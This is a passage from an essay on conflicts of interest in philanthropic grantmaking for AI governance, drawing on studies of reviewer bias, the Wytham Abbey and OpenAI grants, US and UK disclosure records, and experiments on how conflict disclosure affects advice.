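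An earlier version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), describes the design most clearly and is the source of the detailed figures below. It covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would not separate the effect of closeness from that of quality.

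Li got around this by comparing applicants cited by the same total number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and assess more applications, so they have more influence than temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups had similar scientific records, and the same person often served in both roles at different times.

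Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants usually had advanced preliminary results, which they often published even if the NIH turned them down. Li therefore took the papers each applicant published on the same subject within about a year of the review and counted their later citations. A year was too soon for the grant to have paid for much of the work.

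In simplified form, the analysis estimates

chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + dRQ,

where Q is quality and R is closeness to a permanent member. The term cR raises or lowers an applicant's chances regardless of quality, so Li read it as bias. The term dRQ measures how much more strongly the committee responds to quality when it has a close reviewer, so Li read it as expertise.

Having permanent members close to an applicant made the committee both more biased in the applicant's favour and more responsive to quality. The bias raised the chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points for each additional close permanent member, when roughly 21% of applications succeeded. An increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would have had about the same effect. An extra 100 future citations raised an applicant's chances by 0.67 percentage points without a close permanent member and by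 1.09 points with one, which made the committee more than 50% more responsive to quality.

Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated close applicants like distant ones. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports a loss of around 3% for the published version of Li's study. The loss is an argument against removing every reviewer who works in an applicant's area, but it is modest, and a funder might accept it for the sake of fairness.

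Li's result doesn't justify letting grantmakers assess their friends, because the NIH already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. Li studied the remaining reviewers, whose connection to the applicant was intellectual. The bias Li measured favours a line of work and can arise without money or friendship, so it is closer to a grantmaker's loyalty to a strategy.

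AI governance differs from medical research in ways that could change the balance. An NIH meeting had about 30 reviewers, so others could challenge an enthusiastic reviewer, whereas a Coefficient grant may have two main decision-makers. But AI governance has fewer experts, so excluding one might lose more information. Citations are also a poor measure of a policy group's success, because its most useful work may be a memo read by a few officials.

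In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li warned that researchers who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and their applications. The calculation leaves out this effect. Similarly, a think tank that believes Coefficient funds only its friends may never apply, and comparing the proposals Coefficient received would not reveal the loss.

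### When closeness adds little knowledge

Personal connections seem to be a worse source of bias than intellectual ones. *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022), a draft paper about China's main science foundation, counts researchers as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on an earlier grant together. Connected researchers won more than twice as many grants when that member sat on a committee in the year they applied. The effect almost disappeared if the member's committee covered a different field or type of grant.

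After winning, connected researchers published about as many papers as others, but they were first author on 9% fewer, and those papers had 15% fewer citations. The draft's explanation is favouritism. If panel members had been using inside knowledge to find hidden talent, one would expect connected winners to have more first-author papers and more citations than others.

*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) used 37,073 applications to the European Research Council to compare different reviewers' scores for the same proposal. In the first round, reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with the applicant scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. Better information is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers who knew more should have given more very low scores as well as more very high ones, and the extra scores were concentrated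 at the top.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, cite a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to an application judged it more harshly. This is consistent with the idea that reviewers are stricter when they know the subject, but more lenient if they know the applicant, though one experiment is weak evidence.

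Together, these studies support a strict rule for friends and recent collaborators and a looser one for people who merely know the subject. In AI governance, the same people often fall into both groups, because a grantmaker may understand a think tank's work from years of talking to the people who do it. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave more distant reviewers, who tend to rely on surface signals such as the applicants' prestige and how closely a proposal follows the wording of the call, according to *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an opinion article about research funding. Relying on those signals would favour established think tanks over unknown ones.

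### Wytham Abbey

The hardest public case is a grant outside AI governance. In April 2022 the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that was then home to the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, to host conferences and workshops. The house cost about £15 million, and Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, was also on the charity's board.

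Zabel explained the decision publicly in December 2022, when the purchase was attracting criticism, and disclosed both roles. Open Philanthropy had committed the money in late 2021, when it was looking for more ways to spend on work of this kind. It expected a dedicated venue to make useful events easier to hold. It also expected the true cost to be well below the purchase price, because the charity could resell the house. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

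The objection about the conflict of interest would apply even if these reasons showed that the purchase was excellent. One critic, who had worked in charities for 12 years and won grants from at least 50 funders, was astounded that someone could assess a grant of more than £10 million to an organisation on whose board they sat. The critic did not accuse Zabel of bad faith, but thought a colleague could easily have done the assessment. The critic was more worried that a fairly small group of people in effective altruism sat on several boards and were often on both sides of large grants.

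Defenders replied that a board seat matters only if it creates a bias. Zabel did not stand to gain money from the grant. If she had joined the board on Open Philanthropy's behalf, as several of them assumed, her two roles had much the same purpose. They also noted that startup investors routinely take board seats and use what they learn when deciding whether to invest again. Assigning a different investigator, they argued, would have lost the knowledge that made the seat useful.

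A funder, unlike an investor, owns no part of the organisation if it is a charity, which weakens the comparison between them. If the board seat was meant to give Open Philanthropy inside information, the charity had to agree to that. A director who joins at a funder's request may still become attached to the organisation after helping to run it. This attachment is easy to overlook because it brings neither money nor friendship.

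One defender conceded that there was a mild conflict but said Open Philanthropy could waive it, because it was the party the conflict might harm. The critic answered that any organisation can waive a conflict, whether or not it should. If the critic's own charity had paid the critic's spouse $300,000 for services, the critic argued, an auditor would not be satisfied to hear that the charity had considered the payment and decided it was fine. But the spouse's fee would be a private gain, and Zabel had none, so the comparison is weaker than the critic suggested. Both sides could agree that Open Philanthropy should have announced the dual role and its reasons at the start, which it does not appear to have done.

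Coefficient's current policy would discourage the board seat. If Coefficient allowed the seat anyway, its lawyers would have to choose between disclosure, an independent reviewer and recusal, and the size of the grant would be a good reason to go beyond disclosure. Hewlett's policy might have permitted the whole arrangement, which counts against the claim that no serious foundation would allow it. But Hewlett would have required its employee to get permission before joining the board, a fresh disclosure before the recommendation, and a record in its own board's minutes.

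Zabel could also have written down everything she was free to share about the charity and left the recommendation to a colleague. One defender objected, correctly, that this kind of compromise would give the funder only part of the benefit of her knowledge and leave part of the conflict. Still, the colleague would have had most of the relevant facts and no duty to the charity, and a few weeks of a second investigator's time would have cost little compared with a grant of more than £10 million.

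## What the public can find out about these ties

Coefficient's grantmakers keep lists of their conflicts of interest that colleagues can see but outsiders cannot. A relationship disclosure is a statement of the personal or professional ties between a funder's staff and a grantee, and its value depends on who can read it. Suppose the grantmaker for the think tank that studies AI accidents is a close friend of its director. If the grantmaker tells only a manager, the manager can give the renewal to someone else, but nobody outside the foundation learns of the friendship. If the foundation publishes the friendship alongside the grant, a rejected applicant or a journalist can ask how it made the decision. The think tank could also mention the tie in its reports, where officials deciding how far to trust them would see it.

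### The change of policy in 2017

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public explanations of grants. It then generally stopped publishing them and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* still required grantmakers to tell the people who approved a grant about any relevant relationship, and to err on the side of openness if unsure.

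Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its thinking about what information was important to share had evolved, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. It left a few disclosures in place where people had already discussed the ties publicly elsewhere, or where readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant. It also said it might publish new ones when this would help other donors.

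The change affected AI more than most of Open Philanthropy's other work. On 12 August 2017, Issa Rice (riceissa, 2017) counted the grants that came with disclosures. Six of the ten grants on AI risk had one, and those six accounted for 83% of the money. In all other areas combined, 20 of 187 grants had one, or about 11%.

The share of the money is so high mainly because of the $30 million grant to OpenAI. The other five AI grants with disclosures on riceissa's list went to the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, George Mason University and a machine learning institute in Montreal. Without OpenAI, five of nine AI grants had disclosures, covering 46% of the money. That is still several times the rate elsewhere, probably because so few people worked on AI risk at the time and many of them knew one another. The count covers only whether a grant had a disclosure,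 so a casual friendship counts the same as a marriage.

Vipul Naik, who followed the funder closely, noticed the change within weeks and wrote a Facebook post about it on 30 August. He has paid for some of Rice's other work on Open Philanthropy.

### The OpenAI disclosure

Open Philanthropy left its disclosure about the OpenAI grant online. In two sentences near the end of the grant page, it wrote that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

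Without those two sentences, a reader would probably assume that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were independent experts. Earlier on the page, Open Philanthropy said it had discussed the grant with them and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit for its plans "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of these advisers worked for OpenAI, which was about to receive $30 million. They were not neutral, though few people were better placed to judge OpenAI, and their opinion may well have been right.

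In its disclosure, Open Philanthropy did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised it on this grant, or whether anyone had recused themselves from the decision. It has not updated the description since March 2017, before the marriage and the founding of Anthropic. On the donors' own website, Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* covers Karnofsky's board seat but leaves out the shared house and the engagement. Readers who start there will miss these personal ties unless they follow the link to Open Philanthropy.

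Both of Open Philanthropy's exceptions could explain why this disclosure survived. People were discussing the grant in public by the end of March 2017, when Naik posted about it. The ties also mattered to the basic case for the grant, which depended on a partnership between the two organisations. One critic suspected that the disclosure stayed online only because of the earlier publicity, and worried that the public might never hear about a similar conflict today. The worry is reasonable, because the funder decides when an exception applies, and outsiders can't object to an omission they don't know about.

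### Privacy and other reasons for silence

The privacy argument has some merit. A disclosure usually involves two people, and one of them may not work for the funder. If a foundation publishes that a grantmaker used to date a researcher, the researcher's colleagues and parents can read it. Grantmakers might also tell the legal team less if everything they told it could be published.

Open Philanthropy had already become less willing to explain its grants in public. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that it would no longer write about every grant in detail. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI risk deserved funding, and they still gave only a broad outline. He also wrote that details of policy grants could help opponents anticipate what grantees would do next, and that staff might face harassment. General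 readers sent few useful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied on specialists for most of them. Karnofsky preferred "openness" to "transparency", which he thought implied telling people everything.

These are good reasons not to publish the full case for every grant, but they are weaker reasons not to disclose personal ties. The OpenAI disclosure was two sentences long, and readers don't need to understand machine learning to see why an engagement might matter. Relying on specialists for criticism is a particular problem here, because in a small field they are often the friends, advisers or grantees whose ties are in question.

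GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, still publishes its staff's ties with grantees. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025) is detailed enough to include an employee who rented a flat from a grantee's board member for about a year. In late 2019 GiveWell hired Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the research group IDinsight, as its managing director, starting in July 2020. In April 2020, while Shah was still at IDinsight, GiveWell gave the group $150,000, and it acknowledges that his input shaped the decision.

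When GiveWell discloses a tie, it often also explains how it handled the conflict, which Open Philanthropy did not do for its ties to OpenAI. For example, Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two GiveWell grantees are trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. GiveWell says she recuses herself from board decisions about both trustees and their organisations.

Karnofsky's 2016 post contains an answer to this comparison. GiveWell exists mainly to tell the public where to donate, so it has to show why people should trust its recommendations, whereas Open Philanthropy's main aim was to give money away well. Coefficient's position is now a little closer to GiveWell's because it also recommends grants to other donors, although a large donor can ask about conflicts in private. A funder could also protect most people's privacy by leaving out names, for example by writing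 that the investigator had a close personal tie to a senior employee of the grantee and that a colleague had reviewed the grant instead.

Coefficient Giving has not announced a return to publishing ties. Its current conflict of interest policy describes disclosure only to managers, approvers and the legal team, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary didn't mention disclosure to the public either. Neither version rules out publication, so the 2017 approach presumably still applies. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving wrote a short page about most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. New grants now usually get only a database entry, which leaves less room for disclosures.

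### Grants databases

Each of Coefficient's funds has a public database listing the "vast majority" of its grants. Each entry shows who received the money, how much and when, and usually appears within a few months of the award. Coefficient may leave a grant out if publishing it would endanger the grantee, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. It sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first, or combines several similar grants in one entry. It may also publish contracts that resemble grants, but does not promise to.

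The exceptions are probably more relevant to AI governance than to malaria nets. In 2016 Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy might delay publishing even the date, amount and recipient of a grant if those details could reveal its tactics on a contested issue, though he expected such cases to be rare. AI regulation has become much more contested since then, and outsiders can't count the grants that haven't been published. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* of July 2026 says only that the funder publishes "many grants". That wording may reflect legal caution rather than a change of practice.

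Even a complete list of grants would contain little about relationships. Some of Open Philanthropy's older grant pages name the person who recommended the grant, including several for gifts to RAND. But when a page described a grantee's work, the communications team drafted the text, the grantmaker usually approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. This is a sensible way to avoid factual errors, but it left the wording to the people with the most reason to leave out anything awkward.

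Other foundations' databases have similar limits. The MacArthur Foundation publishes the amount and purpose of each award, along with its audited accounts, tax return and a 2017 survey of its grantees by the Center for Effective Philanthropy. Unusually, the survey covers how grantees experienced the foundation's staff, but it cannot show who each grantmaker's friends are.

### American tax returns

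Most US charities must file an annual return, Form 990, and let the public inspect it. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, has included people with ties to a funder. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists Helen Toner as an unpaid director who worked three hours a week. The form has no space for a director's main job, so a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn that she worked at CSET and had once worked for Open Philanthropy.

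OpenAI reported the same three hours for all eight of its outside directors, even though the board fired and reinstated its chief executive that year, so the figure is presumably a rough guess. Sam Altman signed the return on 13 November 2024, almost a year after Toner left the board, and returns commonly appear this late.

An organisation's donors are harder to identify than its directors. OpenAI reported its contributions for the year as a single total of $5,023,159. It also had to list large contributors on Schedule B, but US law lets most charities remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy. The public therefore can't rely on an American think tank's own return to find out who funded it.

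Schedule L covers transactions with insiders, such as a loan to a director or a contract with a director's spouse. Charities answer questions on the main form to determine whether they must complete it, and OpenAI answered no to all of them for 2023. Those questions mostly concern benefits the charity provides to insiders. A grant from a foundation that employs one of the charity's directors is not normally a business transaction, so a think tank could accept $30 million and a new director from the same foundation and still correctly answer no.

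The form also gives the number of independent directors, but under the tax authority's instructions, a director can give the charity any amount of money and still count as independent. OpenAI reported that all three people on its board at the end of 2023 were independent, which is some evidence about their pay and business dealings but little about their loyalty to a funder. It also ticked boxes confirming that it had a written conflict of interest policy, collected disclosures every year and enforced the policy, but the disclosures are private.

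Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, file a different return, Form 990-PF. They must list their directors and each grant they paid, with its recipient, purpose and amount, and their donors' names are public. The form also has a column for the recipient's relationship to the foundation's managers or major donors, but foundations have to fill it in only when the recipient is an individual. A foundation that funds a researcher directly must therefore disclose that she is a relative of its president, but it can leave the column blank if it pays her think tank instead.

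Coefficient's structure makes these returns even less informative. Most of its staff work for Coefficient Giving LLC, and an ordinary limited liability company does not file a Form 990 or publish its tax return. Good Ventures Foundation's Form 990-PF lists many of the grants, but not the grantmakers who recommended them. Organisations that handle money for many donors, such as the National Philanthropic Trust, pay some of the other grants. Their returns list the recipients but don't normally identify who recommended the grants.

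### British charity accounts

A charity registered in England and Wales must name its trustees, who are legally its directors, and the regulator lists them on a public register. Anyone who looked up the Effective Ventures Foundation after it bought Wytham Abbey could have found Claire Zabel among its trustees. The register would not have shown that Zabel had also investigated the grant on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

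Larger charities' accounts include a note on related parties, such as trustees, their close families and organisations they control. The charity has to describe each relationship and the sums involved. If a think tank rents its office from a trustee's company, the rent should appear in this note. But sharing a director does not by itself make two organisations related under the accounting rules, and a foundation that merely employs one of the think tank's trustees usually falls outside the definition too.

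A British charity can usually report donations from related parties as a single total, but it must disclose more if a donor attached conditions that might force it to change its activities significantly. Its accounts therefore show formal conditions better than informal influence. If a trustee donated £1 million without conditions and then argued at every meeting for more work on accident reporting, the accounts would include the donation but wouldn't show that the trustee had pushed for this work.

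### What grantees tell their readers

No general law makes American think tanks name their donors, but many do so voluntarily. CNAS, for instance, groups its donors by the size of their gifts. This is much better than no disclosure, though a single band for everything above $500,000 would not distinguish a $600,000 donor from a $6 million donor. Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout found in a 2025 report for the Quincy Institute, "Big Ideas and Big Money", that more than a third of the leading US foreign policy think tanks disclosed no donors.

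Someone who has been emailed a single report may never see the list of donors on a website. Academic journals deal with this by printing a statement of funding and competing interests in each article. Many medical journals use a standard form that covers the previous 36 months and includes seats on other organisations' boards, so an author who had recently been a director of a relevant charity would have to disclose it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has asked authors to declare their funding and competing interests since 2020. Much AI governance research is published as reports, blog posts and memos, for which each organisation sets its own disclosure rules.

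Readers can also check a report's acknowledgements, one of the few places where informal advice is recorded. If a report on AI accidents thanks a grantmaker for comments on a draft, a reader knows that the funder saw it before publication, but not whether the grantmaker corrected a date or persuaded the authors to drop a recommendation. A grantmaker who suggested the whole project in conversation may not be mentioned at all.

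Organisations can also disclose a tie in a person's biography, as the Carnegie Endowment did with Karnofsky's marriage and his exposure to Anthropic's shares. This suits ties that affect everything a person writes, but only if readers of an article click on the writer's name.

Some smaller funders disclose conflicts for each grant. On Manifund, a website for charitable funding, donors give budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose projects and explain their choices in public. The template for these explanations includes a heading for conflicts of interest, where a regrantor might write that they share a house with the recipient. Regrantors report their own conflicts, so a dishonest one could write "none". But the site shows that people in this small field can publish such ties and still make grants. Coefficient might reply that regrantors accept this publicity when they sign up,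 and that their grants are mostly far smaller than Coefficient's.

### Tracing one grantee

GovAI is a good grantee for testing these records because it is fairly open and its links with Open Philanthropy are well documented. The table covers the four roles a grantmaker may have besides deciding grants.

| Role | What a reader can find about GovAI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Usually nothing, unless a paper thanks a grantmaker | Phone calls, comments on drafts, suggestions about hiring |
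| Strategist | Open Philanthropy's published priorities and the stated purpose of each grant | Who first proposed the work |
| Board member | GovAI's list of directors, and an advisory board that has included Ajeya Cotra | What the advisory board discussed |
| Mover between jobs | Biographies of Ryan Fugate and Luca Righetti | Who handled GovAI's grants before and after each move |

Board seats are the easiest role to check. GovAI publishes the names of its directors and of affiliates at organisations such as RAND. Longterm Wiki lists the members of the advisory board, but not when each of them served.

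The grants are also fairly easy to trace. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* describes a $2.8 million award as general support for research and for training people who want to enter the field. On its page for an earlier $3 million grant, Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in July 2024 but gives no reason. Jaan Tallinn funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant of $60,000 plus $696,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. It is harder to work out how much GovAI depends on each funder. Its revenue was $5.7 million in 2024, but a grant recorded in one year may pay for several years of work.

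Careful readers can also find coincidences that the records do not explain. Fugate moved from GovAI to Open Philanthropy in the same month as the $2.8 million award. There is no sign that Fugate was involved in the award, and Open Philanthropy had probably made most of the decision before Fugate arrived. But only people inside Open Philanthropy know who handled the grant. A single published sentence saying who handled it would inform the public and protect Fugate.

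### Experiments on disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah pointed out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and leaves people free to make up their own minds, but experiments suggest that it can make advice worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but they received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. When the advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, their average suggestion was $16.48. When the advisers earned more if the estimators guessed too high, and the estimators didn't know this, the average rose to $20.16. It rose to $24.16 when the experimenters told the estimators about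 the advisers' incentive.

Compared with honest advice, the hidden conflict had added

20.16 − 16.48 = $3.68,

while the disclosed conflict added

24.16 − 16.48 = $7.68,

or about twice as much. Cain and colleagues thought that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had warned people, and also exaggerated more because they expected people to discount what they said. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this.

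Something similar could happen inside a foundation. A grantmaker who tells a manager that the organisation's director is a friend might then feel free to argue for the grant as strongly as possible, and the manager might allow for some bias, but not enough. However, the advisers in the experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect. A manager can compare a grantmaker's enthusiasm with how earlier grants turned out.

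Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* later tested whether reputation solves the problem, again using jars of coins but giving advisers a reason to care what clients thought of them. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition offers little protection to an AI governance think tank, which can't easily switch to another funder of Coefficient's size.

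Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In "The Burden of Disclosure" (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2013), Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. If a grantmaker recommends that a think tank work with another organisation and mentions being on its board, the think tank's director may find it harder to refuse than if the grantmaker hadn't mentioned the board seat. The pressure was weaker when people learned about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private, which is a reason to list ties on a public page as well as mention them in conversation.

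The most encouraging results come from experiments in which advisers could avoid the conflict. In "Nothing to Declare" (*Psychological Science*, 2014), Sah and Loewenstein first tested advisers who could not avoid it, and disclosure again led to more biased advice. They then let advisers choose between a payment scheme with a conflict and one without. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were less likely to accept one, and voluntary disclosure had a similar effect. Money may have been part of the reason, because advisers earned more when people followed their advice, and people were more likely to follow it when advisers could declare that they had no conflict.

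The effect of disclosure may also depend on professional norms. Sah's "Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms" (*Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their profession expected them to put clients first, and could increase it when they thought self-interest was normal. Grantmaking has no licence or shared professional code, so new grantmakers probably learn what is normal mostly from colleagues.

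Readers may not make much use of a disclosure even when they see it. In a trial that Leslie John and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal randomly decided whether to show its reviewers the authors' conflict of interest disclosures. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, who gave practically the same quality ratings whether or not they saw the disclosures. If expert reviewers don't adjust for disclosed conflicts, busy congressional aides probably won't either.

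Public disclosure may do more good by discouraging grantmakers from taking some roles than by changing what readers believe. A grantmaker might decline a board seat if it would be listed beside every grant to the organisation. But a disclosure rule would have little effect on a friendship that began at university, before either person had heard of AI governance.
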